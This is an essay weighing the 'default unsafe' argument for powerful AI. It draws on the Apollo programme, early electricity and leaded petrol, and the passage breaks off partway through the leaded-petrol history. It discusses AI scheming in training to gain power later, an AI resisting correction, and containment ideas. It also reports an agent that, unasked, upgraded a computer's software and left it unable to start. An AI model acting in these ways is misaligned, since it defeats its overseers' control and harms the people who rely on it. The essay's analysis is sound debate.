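# The "default unsafe" argument: who should bear the burden of proof for powerful AI

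## What the argument claims

The "default unsafe" argument is that advanced AI should be shown to be safe before people build or use it. Most new products are treated the opposite way, in that a company may sell a new phone or app until somebody shows that it does harm. A group of researchers and writers have made this argument for more than a decade. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. They doubt that anyone yet knows how to align such a system, which means getting it to pursue the aims its makers intend.

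Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety to general audiences, put the argument briefly. If something is going to have enormous influence on the world, he said, and you don't know what that influence will be, "this thing is unsafe until you can convince me that it's safe". He called this "default unsafe". In his comparison with the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, people ask him why he assumes the crew won't land and come home safely, and he answers that the builders don't know what they are doing.

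The words come from an interview, and a partial transcript of it circulated in October 2024. The transcriber paraphrased two parts in square brackets: the contrast with electricity and the telephone, which people could expect to turn out fine, and the detail that the rocket has every human on board. The host made the remark that a person can electrocute only so many people one by one. The recording may be from before 2024. One possible source is MLST's *There is a good chance this kills everyone* (2023), a podcast interview with Miles that has a chapter on a "Moon landing analogy". Another is Futurati Podcast's *The case for taking AI Safety seriously*.

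### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will have very large effects on the world.
2. Nobody knows which effects those will be.
3. When effects are very large, not knowing what they will be is itself a reason for caution.
4. So whoever makes the technology must show that it is safe, and until then everyone should treat it as unsafe.

Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, with its effects spread over several decades, can reject the argument at its first step. The host's remark about electrocution is a similar objection, since limited harm calls for less caution. Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur and podcast host, distinguishes self-driving cars, which have one specific purpose and won't surprise their makers by starting to do science, from systems that can do science and pursue long-range goals. If he is right, the argument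 doesn't apply to most AI products, only to a fairly small number of general-purpose systems.

The companies that build those systems can't easily deny that the effects will be large. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told developers in October 2024 that people would give AI agents tasks worth a month of human work, get them back in an hour, and eventually run a thousand at a time. Rob Miles went further in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, an interview with Liron Shapira for the podcast Doom Debates, saying that the people running these companies think they are building a god. That is his description of them, but it captures how awkward it is to promise to transform the world and then ask for the same presumption of safety as an ordinary household appliance.

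The claim that nobody knows the effects is too broad. Miles thinks some things about AI are quite predictable. He told Shapira that he had not learned much about AI since 2022, because it was already fairly clear that language models would keep improving as developers made them bigger. But in his view, nobody knows what a very capable system will do with its capability.

A minor incident from 2024 illustrates the premise. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an AI agent to find a computer on his home network and connect to it, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent connected to the computer. Then, without being asked, it upgraded much of the software, including the core of the operating system, and edited the startup settings, after which the computer no longer started. Someone who rejects the premise can reply that engineers learn to foresee and fix such problems, and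 that AI training has turned out to tolerate mistakes fairly well. The strength of that reply depends on whether the behaviour of weaker systems is a good guide to the behaviour of stronger ones.

The step from ignorance to caution is probably the most contestable, because effects that nobody can foresee might also be very good. Technology has on the whole reduced disease and violence, so a person who knew nothing else about a new invention could reasonably expect it to do good. Miles answers that there are more bad outcomes than good ones, so a process nobody steers will miss the good ones (the small-target argument). Others justify caution with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain.

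Miles also gave Shapira an example, for a different purpose, in which ignorance clearly calls for care. People in various parts of the world wash cassava root many times before eating it, often without being able to say why. The bad taste goes after a couple of washings, and a newcomer who stopped there would poison himself over several years without noticing anything wrong. Not knowing what the extra washings do is a good reason to keep doing them. But the washing has a long track record, which a new technology lacks, so the example supports caution about dropping safeguards more directly than caution about inventing things.

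Even if caution is right, it doesn't follow that the maker has to prove the system safe. A government could run the tests, or courts could make the maker pay for any damage afterwards. Putting the duty on the maker requires a further reason, for instance that the maker knows the system best and collects the profit. The argument also risks applying to too many inventions. When the journalist Sigal Samuel objected that OpenAI was out to change the world without asking anyone's consent, the economist Robin Hanson replied that all innovation does that. He has a point, so a defender of the argument has to use the claims about size and ignorance to explain why AI, unlike the printing press, is one of the few inventions that need permission.

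### Burden, standard and presumption

Miles's sentence combines three ideas that a simple court case can separate. Ann sues Ben for 500 pounds that she says she lent him. The court starts by assuming that Ben owes her nothing. This is a presumption, something people accept as true until somebody proves otherwise. Ann has the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence, so she loses if neither of them produces any. The standard of proof is how strong her evidence must be. In a civil court, she has to show that the loan is more likely than not. If the state had charged Ben with stealing the same 500 pounds, the prosecutor would have had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

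Now Ann produces a signed note, and Ben says he has already paid her back. Ben then has to prove the repayment. The burden of proof can therefore fall on different people for different questions within one dispute, so there may be no single burden of proof for AI.

Miles objects to the standard of proof in the public debate as much as to who bears the burden. He says people assume AIs are safe until he gives them an airtight case for danger. When he describes one of ten thousand ways things could go wrong, they explain why that one wouldn't happen, and if he then describes another, they say his story keeps changing. A critic who must make an airtight case loses whether or not AI is dangerous. Some sceptics have asked for more definite evidence. They want to see a working AI, built by current methods, that turns on its makers in a simulated environment, along with a technical reason to expect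 the same in larger systems. This still leaves the burden on the critic, but somebody could meet that standard.

Miles reverses the presumption and the burden of proof. His only standard of proof is "convince me", which leaves open how much evidence is enough and who judges it. He was more exact with Shapira. He imagined the engineers of a skyscraper arguing over whether the chance that it collapses and kills everyone inside is 80 per cent or less than 5 per cent, and then deciding to build it and find out. For a bridge or a new aircraft, he said, the only debate worth having is about how many nines follow the "99 point" in the probability that it doesn't kill everyone. Shapira suggested that if everyone agreed on a risk of one in 10,000, most people could leave the problem to a few specialists. Miles didn't commit to a figure and said he didn't know what bridge builders use.

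Miles said the evidence should take the form of a coherent technical argument that catastrophe will not happen, and that the developer should have checked its assumptions and logic with great care. The remaining risk would then be that the argument contains a mistake. This is a demanding standard, and someone could agree that developers bear the burden of proof but think Miles sets the standard too high. Requiring developers only to pass a fixed list of tests would also place the burden on them, but it would be much easier to meet.

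### A prediction and a rule

The prediction that AI will go badly is different from the rule that, while the outcome is unknown, nobody should go ahead until someone has shown that doing so is safe. People often confuse the two, and Miles's own remarks contain both.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that superintelligent AI will kill everyone if anyone builds it. In a 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, he discussed the "alien drives" that emerge from AI training and the difficulty of predicting systems that people grow rather than craft. A critic can dispute such a prediction by arguing that these drives don't emerge or that developers can control them.

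The "default unsafe" rule doesn't depend on a precise forecast. When Shapira asked Miles for his probability of catastrophe, Miles said that he didn't know, and that anyone whose estimate was below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent was overconfident. That range is almost useless as a forecast, but it amply supports the rule because Miles regards any probability above a fraction of a percent as unacceptable.

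Someone can expect a technology to be safe and still refuse to go ahead with it. Let *B* be the benefit if the technology turns out safe, *H* the harm if it doesn't, and *p* the probability of harm. If only the average result counts, going ahead is better than holding back when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, which means when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is a thousand times as large as the benefit, that threshold is about 0.1 per cent, so someone who is 99 per cent sure the technology is safe could still refuse. These numbers are made up, and much of the real dispute is about how large *H* is.

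Miles made a similar point to Shapira about the Cold War. He said that people who thought the risk of nuclear war was unacceptably high were right even though the war never came, while those who were certain it would come were wrong. Conversely, a person might expect AI to go badly and still oppose the rule because they think only careful developers would obey it.

What people believe about the danger also affects how great it is. Miles remarked that if everybody thought the probability of catastrophe was 99 per cent, the actual probability would be lower, because people would act. Most of his uncertainty is about how humanity will respond, and much less is about the technical questions.

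A critic who shows that alignment is easier than a Moon landing weakens the prediction, but the rule still applies until the critic or the developer shows that AI is safe to the required standard.

### What would need permission

Miles calls a thing unsafe but doesn't specify which act should wait for proof. This hardly matters for a rocket, since designing one puts no crew at risk and the launch is the obvious point to decide. AI development, however, has several steps that could require permission: research into new methods, training a large model, internal use (a company's own staff testing the model or putting it to work), and public release.

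In October 2024, Altman said OpenAI's practice was to work out where capabilities were going and then make the resulting system safe. He called iterative deployment, in which the company releases models in steps and learns along the way, its best safety system. This approach makes sense if any problems before and during each step are small enough to repair. But if a model is capable enough, a check at public release would come too late, because training the model or testing it inside the company could already be dangerous, and someone could steal it before the safety work is finished.

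Before training, an AI system doesn't exist, so a developer who must show that it will be safe can offer only forecasts and tests of smaller models. A standard of proof that is reasonable at release may be impossible to meet before training, in which case requiring it amounts to a ban. Some people openly call for a ban. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against building superintelligence, proposed with colleagues in 2024 to prohibit AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that can break out of the environment in which they run. The first category is hard to define, because a programmer who writes AI software with an AI assistant is already using AI to improve AI.

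### Whether a burden can be true or false

Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism (a movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits), holds roughly the opposite of Miles's rule. His "proactionary principle" puts the burden of proof on the people who propose restrictions. Neither an experiment nor a deduction from facts that both men accept could show which of them is right. People will choose a rule according to whether they love or fear technology. On this view, they can argue forever about who "should" carry the burden without learning anything about AI.

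The objection seems correct, but it doesn't make the choice of a burden of proof arbitrary. People judge a speed limit by its effects on crashes and journey times, not by whether it is true, and they can judge a burden of proof in much the same way, by the errors it leads to. These errors are wrong approvals, which allow something harmful, and wrong refusals, which block or delay something beneficial. A presumption of safety will tend to produce more wrong approvals, and a presumption of danger more wrong refusals.

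Comparing the harms of delaying AI with the harms of proceeding still requires some agreement about what counts. An enthusiast who expects AI to conquer disease can measure each day of delay by the number of people disease kills that day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts future generations, and concludes that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed. Someone who gives no weight to people who don't yet exist will get a different total from the same facts.

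The results can also be hard to interpret. Miles's example is the millennium bug, a fault that threatened to make computers mishandle dates in the year 2000. Programmers checked and fixed the software on critical systems, very little went wrong, and many people now remember the episode as a fuss about nothing.

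## The Saturn V comparison

Miles complains that the builders of his imaginary Moon rocket don't know what they are doing. The builders of the real Saturn V knew a great deal, but one crew still died on the ground and another nearly died in space.

### What reaching the Moon took

Engineers already had the physics they needed to reach the Moon. Isaac Newton published the laws of motion and gravity in 1687, and by the 1960s astronomers could calculate the Moon's position years ahead. The engineers needed those calculations because the Moon moves about a kilometre every second, so a rocket pointed straight at it at launch would arrive three days later roughly 260,000 kilometres away from it.

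The engineers had much less experience of building such a large machine. Bilstein's *Stages to Saturn* (1980) puts the workforce at about 300,000 people in 20,000 companies. Every part of a Saturn V flew only once, so the engineers couldn't test-fly the rocket for hundreds of hours as they would a new aeroplane, and they learned mostly on the ground. Technicians ran each of the five main engines on a test stand for an average of 650 seconds before its flight, in which it burned for about 150 seconds. In March 1967 the teams preparing the first Saturn V had a list of 1,200 problems and planned to fix 80 a day. One was a stray bolt inside an engine. In June they took the assembled rocket apart again because its second stage had flawed welds.

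Some conditions in space were hard to copy on the ground, so NASA sent instruments up first. Three satellites counted the tiny meteoroids that hit them, and the results confirmed that the planned spacecraft was strong enough. On a flight in 1966, a television camera inside a fuel tank showed how liquid hydrogen behaves when it is weightless.

The engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, wanted to test the rocket itself in the same gradual way, flying a working first stage with dummy stages on top and then adding one working stage at a time. George Mueller, NASA's new head of crewed spaceflight, thought this was too slow and too expensive. Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, ordered them to fly all three stages together on the first launch, with a spacecraft on top. He also wanted a crew on the third flight, not the seventh.

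According to Bilstein, von Braun's senior staff reacted with "shock and incredulity". In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a NASA book, one of the Marshall engineers recalled that they had learned the hard way not to make more than one major change between test flights. Another asked how anyone could work out the chance that a first stage would succeed on its first flight. Dieter Grau, also at Marshall, wrote years later that Mueller couldn't guarantee that his plan would succeed and his opponents couldn't guarantee that it would fail.

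Neither Mueller nor his opponents could have proved in advance whether the flight would work, so whichever side bore the burden of proof would have lost the argument. Mueller was in charge, so he got his way. It helped that nobody would be on board. A failure would have destroyed a rocket and spacecraft worth about 180 million dollars and wasted a good deal of time, but it would not have killed anyone.

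The Saturn V first flew on 9 November 1967. NASA's *55 Years Ago* describes the mission as an all-up test, the agency's term for trying every stage at once. The flight went almost perfectly, and von Braun then admitted to a colleague that he hadn't believed such a flight was possible on the first try.

### What went wrong

Ten months earlier, on 27 January 1967, a flash fire killed the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft's cabin during a routine check on the launch pad. They were due to fly in February. The disaster, now known as Apollo 1, complicates the idea that proof is due at launch, because the fire happened during a check that the people in charge had treated as preparation for the dangerous part. People who worry about training an AI, or about using it inside a company before release, are worried about a similar mistake.

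The second Saturn V flew without a crew on 4 April 1968, as Apollo 6. About two minutes after launch the whole rocket began to shake lengthwise. Later, two of the five engines on the second stage shut down, and the engine on the third stage wouldn't restart in orbit. Investigators traced the engine trouble to a thin fuel line that had broken. The electrical signal that should have shut an oxygen valve on the damaged second-stage engine went to the engine next to it, so both engines stopped.

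The investigators then tried to break the same kind of line on the ground. They used higher pressures and stronger vibration than any flight would produce, and the line held. When they put eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight broke within 100 seconds. In the earlier tests, the liquid hydrogen had been cold enough to turn the air around the line into liquid, which collected under the line's metal covering and damped the vibration. In space there is no air to do this.

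Engineers replaced the flexible part of the line with simple bends, and by August they had demonstrated the repair on a test stand. In December 1968 the next Saturn V carried three men around the Moon. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded while Apollo 13 was on its way to the Moon. The crew could not land there, but they used their lunar lander as a lifeboat and got home alive.

NASA launched 32 Saturn rockets of all types, and twelve people walked on the Moon. William Lucas, then director of Marshall, wrote in the foreword to Bilstein's book that none of the rockets had failed, although officials had expected to lose half of the first ten. His count is generous, since it treats Apollo 6 as a success. Von Braun said of that flight, "With three engines out, we just cannot go to the Moon." The count also leaves out Apollo 1 and Apollo 13, where the fault was in the spacecraft rather than the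 rocket.

Miles can point to this record as evidence that even people with good theory and enormous resources get things wrong on projects like this. But the experts were also too pessimistic. As late as September 1967, Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's centre for crewed flight in Houston, thought a landing before 1970 was unlikely. Their pessimism was a poor forecast, though it was probably useful because it made them test so much.

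### A small target

The Moon fills about one part in 200,000 of the whole sky. Someone who fires a rocket in a random direction will almost certainly miss it, and an onlooker can be sure of this without knowing where the rocket will end up. Miles similarly argues that most of the things a superintelligence could want would be bad for people, so anyone who expects a good result should explain how they plan to get one. He makes this argument without claiming to know what a superintelligence would want.

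Philosophers and AI researchers call this a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form. If you draw from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys and have no strong reason to expect a Y, you should expect an X. NASA had a strong reason to expect its rockets to reach the Moon, because its engineers had calculated the route. People disagree about whether the training process is a reason of that kind to expect safe AI.

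The best-known attack on counting arguments is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It responds to Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith argued that a huge variety of long-term goals could lead an AI to scheme, while an AI that behaves well sincerely needs fairly specific goals. By this reasoning, there are "more" possible schemers, so other things equal, training should produce one.

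Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that AI can't learn arithmetic. Suppose a neural network is trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers, and it sees the answers to only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. It could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs and still have a perfect score in training. The number of ways to get that perfect score therefore has more than 430 million digits, and in almost all of them the network gets nearly every new sum wrong. Real networks still learn to add, though someone who simply counted the possibilities would expect the training to fail.

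Tom Goldstein and colleagues also showed that bad networks exist, by deliberately training some to do well on the training examples and badly on new ones. These networks had nearly perfect training scores but did hardly better than a coin toss on new examples. An ordinary network of the same kind got 98.5 per cent of the new examples right. The usual training method, which adjusts a network's internal settings a little at a time to reduce errors, avoided the bad networks even though their settings were often very similar to the good one's.

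Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about them. The probabilities then depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Someone could reason that any event either happens or doesn't, and so has a 50 per cent chance.

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to a common creationist argument. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that very few of them do anything, and conclude that proteins can't have arisen by chance. This ignores natural selection, which keeps the ones that work. The comparison is good but limited, because selection only explains why proteins work for the creature that makes them. The proteins in snake venom, for example, help the snake by harming its prey. Likewise, training explains why an AI gets good scores, but a pessimist can accept that and still think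 the AI is dangerous.

### What training selects

Defenders of counting have replied that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger and other AI safety researchers recommend counting the possible settings of the millions or billions of internal numbers that a network's behaviour depends on. Far more of these settings produce a simple rule, such as ordinary addition, than produce any particular complicated rule. Someone who counts settings should therefore expect networks to learn simple rules, including addition, so on this view the arithmetic example doesn't undermine counting.

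This reply saves the counting argument but makes it depend mainly on simplicity. If simple rules are much more likely than complicated ones, it's no longer obvious what the number of bad goals adds. One critic gave the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but anyone who guesses about 60 per cent heads will be close. To restore Miles's argument, a defender has to show that the simple goals are mostly bad. Some defenders believe they are, saying that helpfulness takes a lot of specifying, whereas an AI could pick up some arbitrary goal very easily.

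Both sides can draw on an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right and ignore the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the AI learned to go for the coin. An optimist can point out that many strange rules would also have fitted those few extra levels, yet the AI learned the sensible one. But the researchers could see on the screen exactly what had gone wrong. With a more capable system, people may not know what has gone wrong or how to change the training to fix it.

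Using today's networks as evidence has a more serious problem. Suppose an AI understands that it is in training and wants something its developers would dislike. Its best strategy is to give the right answers until training is over. A good training score would then be compatible with almost any goal, so it would be very weak evidence of which goal the AI has. An AI that plays a simple video game can't reason like this, and one defender of counting who made the point also doubted that it was a good way to think about current language models. So the successes Belrose and Pope describe come mostly from systems that couldn't scheme even if they had a reason to.

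Belrose and Pope give positive reasons for expecting no scheming. Networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes a little, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle sign that nobody was watching. They also argue that a deep network works like a collection of shallower ones, which would have trouble with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to need. These points seem reasonable, but they are weak support for Belrose and Pope's estimate that the chance of scheming emerging by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, because they describe tendencies of existing networks that may not hold once deception becomes useful enough.

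The dispute grew again after Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, published their book in 2025. On its website, they argue that AIs won't want what developers train them to want "because there are many ways to perform well in training". A critic objected that this reasoning would also rule out image recognition and assistants that follow instructions in other languages after training on English ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the broader complaint that Soares and Yudkowsky offer no theory that data could prove wrong.

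That is a fair complaint about a confident prediction, but it has less force against the request for a plan. Someone can ask a rocket engineer how he intends to reach the Moon without having a testable theory of where the rocket will go instead. The counting argument alone is weak evidence that AI will go badly, but refuting it doesn't supply the missing plan.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

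Apollo crews didn't need perfect aim to reach the Moon because they could correct their course on the way. When two engines failed on Apollo 6, the rocket's computer worked out a new path and steered along it with the remaining engines, and the spacecraft still reached orbit. A small target is much less worrying when people can notice that they are off course and correct it.

AI developers are used to correcting mistakes too. Training a neural network involves many choices that can be wrong, and if the results are poor, engineers change the settings and train it again. Training tolerates mistakes so well that one researcher described it as almost the reverse of Murphy's law, the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Others worry that this tolerance could disappear once a model helps produce the data it later learns from, because small errors could then compound.

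Yudkowsky argues that at some point correction stops being possible, because a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would not let people repair it. He used to call this the "oneshot" aspect of the problem, and people replied that developers can run as many experiments as they like. He agreed that they can, but thought this missed the point, and in 2024 he tried to explain the argument again using a space probe as an analogy.

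Engineers who send a probe to Mars test it thoroughly on the ground. Probes still fail, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, because conditions in space are never exactly the same as in the test and nobody can fix the probe after launch. The fuel line that failed on Apollo 6 is as good an example as any Yudkowsky gives. The ground tests were harsher than the flight in every way the engineers had thought of, but they took place in air, and the engineers hadn't considered how its absence in space would affect the line.

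Yudkowsky then asks whether testing could ever be enough without a theory. Suppose people who know no physics want to build a bridge. They load a cart with ten times the weight they expect the bridge to carry and pull it across with a rope. Even if the bridge holds, it may fail later because mortar crumbles and wood rots. They therefore have to repeat the test every year and after every flood. They also have to make sure nobody drives a heavier cart across than they planned for. Yudkowsky would have them write down all of these assumptions so they can think about what might make each one false.

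Even then, soldiers could march across in step and set the bridge swinging. In 1850, a bridge at Angers, France, collapsed under marching troops, killing 226 people. Yudkowsky says builders need a theory to know to test for this. In his view, the people building superintelligence have neither a theory nor a list of assumptions, and their plan amounts to sending smaller carts across first.

The shaking on Apollo 6 had a similar cause. The engines pulsed about 5.5 times a second, and about two minutes into the flight the rocket's natural vibration came close to the same rate. Engineers had theory to work with, but they also knew what to look for because earlier rockets had shaken the same way. They cured the problem by putting pockets of helium gas in the oxygen lines to act as shock absorbers. Yudkowsky accepts that people normally learn from failures like this. After a bridge collapses, the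 survivors build better bridges and humanity carries on. But he claims that nobody would survive the equivalent accident with a superintelligence.

Whether he is right depends a lot on why a mistake would be impossible to repair. A Mars probe is out of reach because it is millions of kilometres away. An AI runs on computers that people own and can switch off, so it is out of reach only if it is able to stop them and wants to. Someone who thinks that AIs will remain easy to control, or will have no wish to resist, can therefore reject this argument for the same reasons they reject the rest of the case for danger.

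Apollo 13 also shows that a crew can survive a failure far from home. The astronauts had a second spacecraft attached to the first, with its own oxygen and engine, and help from engineers on the ground. Some people hope that older, trustworthy AI systems will similarly still be strong enough to contain a newer one that goes wrong. This could work if the gap in ability is small, but a sudden jump would leave the older systems with little chance.

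Another suggestion is to test a powerful AI in a simulated world, cut off from the real one. This would be like a flight without a crew, and NASA learned a great deal from those. Apollo 6 was an embarrassment in April, but because nobody was aboard, its problems were solved by August. People who have considered the idea for AI doubt whether a simulation could be realistic enough to teach them anything and secure enough to contain the AI. Apollo 6 makes the first doubt hard to dismiss, since even a small difference between ground tests and flight had hidden the fault.

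### What getting it right first time costs

Yudkowsky has compared AI to rockets for years. In a fictional dialogue about a "rocket alignment problem", he described people who want to fly to the Moon before anyone has worked out calculus or how the planets move. The engineers among them would rather build better aircraft and deal with steering later. The dialogue was meant to explain his view that researchers lack the basic ideas they would need to aim AI, but it gives no independent reason to think he is right. One reader sided with the engineers, saying they could have fitted a rough curve to the results of a few flights without a complete theory of gravity.

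In April 2023 SpaceX's Starship rocket blew up on its first full test flight, and Yudkowsky returned to the subject. He argued that aligning a superintelligence is like landing that rocket safely on the first attempt, which people evidently can't do. Many readers thought the comparison was unfair. SpaceX hadn't tried especially hard to avoid an explosion, because blowing up an empty rocket and learning from it was cheaper.

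A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gave the most useful answer. He accepted for the sake of argument that deploying a powerful AI without losing control of it is exactly as hard as getting a record-size rocket right the first time. He then asked how much that adds to the cost. If it adds 10 per cent, the problem is real but manageable. If it doubles the cost, the problem is worse but still a long way from doom. If it multiplies the cost by ten, there is a hard political problem, because somebody has to make companies pay. Starship's failure suggested to him only that avoiding every failure would have cost at least 1 per cent more, or maybe 10.

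Another commenter thought this was far too optimistic. He argued that no budget could bring the chance of failure to zero, and that even on a generous assumption, cutting it from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would take ten times the money and time. Cutting it to 0.1 per cent would then take a hundred times as much, and he expected the real increase to be steeper. Christiano, if it was him, replied that this would be like needing ten people for 90 per cent reliability and a hundred million for 99.99 per cent, and that he didn't know of any project that had worked that way.

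Christiano also pointed out a confusion between having no opportunity to experiment and having no second chance after a failure. The crew of the first flight around the Moon had no second chance, but they relied on years of experiments. AI developers can also experiment on weaker systems for years before they build one that could be catastrophic. Christiano's opponent, who writes reliable software for a living, said that it almost never works the first time, however well he understands the job. That is a good reason to want experiments, and Christiano agreed that they were necessary. They disagreed about how far lessons from safe experiments carry over to the dangerous case.

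Apollo gives some support to Christiano. Flying all three stages at once was cheaper than the cautious plan, which would have taken four separate flights and hundreds of millions of dollars more. So doing something right the first time can save money if the ground testing is good enough. But this is only one flight, the man in charge of building the rocket was surprised that it worked, and the next flight went wrong.

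The commenter rejected Yudkowsky's use of the analogy, but he still said that a company shouldn't count on the fastest and easiest route turning out fine. He said it should expect to give up some of its lead over competitors, or to work under rules that forbid that route. This is fairly close to what Miles wants. They differ mainly about how much developers will have to give up for safety.

### A clear target and a willing crew

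NASA specified in advance what a successful Saturn V flight would look like, including when each stage should stop burning and how fast the rocket should be going by then. On the first flight, the first stage separated within 1.2 seconds of the predicted time. Miles asks AI developers to show him this kind of plan, and nobody can currently produce anything like it for a superintelligence. His request seems reasonable whatever one thinks of the argument from counting possible goals.

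Part of the reason is that nobody can define the target. The Moon is in one place, and everyone can see whether a crew has landed on it. People disagree about what a good future with superintelligence would be, and they might take a long time to discover that they had got a bad one. This might make alignment harder than a Moon landing. But alignment might also be easier, because many different futures could be good enough, and because an AI that learns from human writing starts with a lot of information about what people want. One critic of Miles's comparison thinks alignment is the easier target for similar reasons. The analogy can't settle which is harder, because a rocket doesn't learn from the people who build it.

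The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. Apollo's astronauts were volunteers who knew they might die, and they bore most of the risk. Even an uncrewed rocket can affect people who never agreed to the risk. When Starship's launch pad broke up, it threw dust over places where people lived, and the American aviation regulator grounded the rocket while it investigated. In Miles's version, every human is on board. Connor Leahy, who campaigns against building superintelligence, said in 2024 that building it would be far more ethical if about 75 per cent of voters had given informed consent. Yudkowsky, responding to the same debate, said he would mind everyone dying almost exactly as much if 51 per cent had voted for it.

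After Apollo 6, NASA required its own engineers to find the cause of each failure and demonstrate the repairs before it would let three volunteers fly. This put the burden of proof on the builder, and it is hard to see why that burden should be lighter for powerful AI, where everyone is exposed to the risk. However, NASA's standard of proof was far below the string of nines that Miles has in mind. It launched three men on the third Saturn V ever flown, eight months after the second, Apollo 6, had lost three engines.

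## Electricity, the telephone and leaded petrol

Miles contrasted his rocket with electricity and the telephone, which both turned out fine. But electricity killed many people first, and engineers worked out most of the safety rules after those deaths.

### Wires over the street

In the 1880s American companies hung electric lighting wires over city streets, close to existing telegraph and telephone lines. Harold Brown wrote to Thomas Edison on 22 October 1889 with a list of people killed by electric lighting: 10 in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. Brown thought his list covered little more than half of the deaths, but he had a motive to count generously. He was an ally of Edison, whose direct current competed with the high-voltage alternating current that Brown wanted to restrict. In the summer of 1889 a fruit dealer in Pueblo, Colorado, died on the pavement after touching a lamp, and a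 dangling wire killed a child in Wichita, Kansas. A report in the Worcester Spy, a Massachusetts newspaper, put the toll that October at two or three men a week, or more than a hundred a year.

The wires also started fires. A traveller writing in the Scientific American Supplement came across seven accidents on one short trip, among them burnt-out offices and a gutted house. He traced all of them to overhead wires that had fallen and touched other wires.

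Insurers already required lighting companies to insulate their wires, but the standard was poor. Brown wrote to the New York Post in June 1889 that it was an open secret among electricians that the approved wire had weak insulation when new and practically none in the rain. *Death in the Wires*, in the Wilmington News, reported that in October the mayor of New York, Hugh Grant, said nobody could insulate electric wires well enough to make them safe, and that Edison agreed. Edison complained in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that experts had contradicted each other so often that the public couldn't reach any conclusion. Brown told Edison in a letter of 7 November 1889 that the city's Health Department wanted to limit alternating current to 260 volts. By February 1890 a New Zealand newspaper had reprinted *Electric Lighting*, a magazine item reporting that public electric lighting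 in New York had "utterly collapsed".

Companies, insurers and city governments then fixed the problems one at a time. They buried cables, improved insulation and fitted fuses, which cut the current when a wire carries too much. Insurers paid for the fires, so they had a reason to find out what caused them. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical engineer, used insurers' money to open a testing laboratory in Chicago. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical goods. In 1897 insurers, engineers and architects agreed on the first National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules that experts have revised every few years since. Over the following decades electricity went from a luxury to something in nearly every American home, and the risk to each user fell so far that few people now think about it.

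A strict version of Miles's rule would have worked badly for electricity. If New York had demanded proof in 1889 that high-voltage wires were safe, the lighting companies couldn't have supplied it, and Thomas Edison, the country's most famous electrical inventor, would have testified against them. The city would have avoided some deaths, but it would have given up alternating current, which now supplies most buildings in the world.

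### What a telephone could do

The telephone ran on a very weak current, so it could hardly hurt anyone who used it. Brown's list includes telephone workers, such as Henry Goodyear, a lineman who died in St Louis on 31 August 1889, but the current that killed them came from the lighting companies.

The telephone's social effects were much larger, and nobody foresaw most of them. Early telephone companies sold the device mainly to businesses and were slow to see that people would use it to chat. The telephone later let firms put their offices far from their factories, helped ambulances arrive sooner and let fraudsters reach people at home. Telephone lines also carried the early internet. Someone who watched Alexander Graham Bell demonstrate his invention in 1876 couldn't have listed these effects, let alone shown that they would be good on balance.

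The premise that nobody knows the effects was also true of the telephone. People couldn't know which accidents it would cause, but they could be fairly confident about the worst it could do by itself, since a machine that carries a voice along a wire can't wipe out a city. Miles's argument therefore needs the stronger premise that nobody knows how bad the worst effects of powerful AI could be.

### When accidents can teach

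Learning from accidents worked for electricity because the harm had four features. They can serve as conditions for deciding when it is reasonable to let people use a technology first and correct it later:

- **Local:** each accident hurts only a few people or buildings, so everyone else is still there to respond.
- **Visible:** people notice that something bad has happened.
- **Soon traced:** investigators can find the cause before the technology has spread much further.
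- **Repairable:** people can change the technology at a bearable cost, and society recovers from the damage already done.

The fruit dealer's death met all of these conditions, although the death itself could not be undone. He died in public beside the lamp, and the lamp's owner could replace it or switch it off. A technology can meet some of the conditions and fail others. A nuclear explosion is easy to see and trace, but it isn't local. A chemical that slowly causes a common disease may harm few people in any one street, yet the harm can go unnoticed for decades because the disease has many other causes.

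Even when the conditions hold, somebody has to look for the cause and be free to publish what they find. Insurers had a financial reason to look for the causes of electrical fires. But the companies that sold leaded petrol also paid for most of the research on it.

### Lead goes into petrol

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in which the fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Treating a gallon cost about a penny. *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the work, calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could bring in about 36 million dollars a year.

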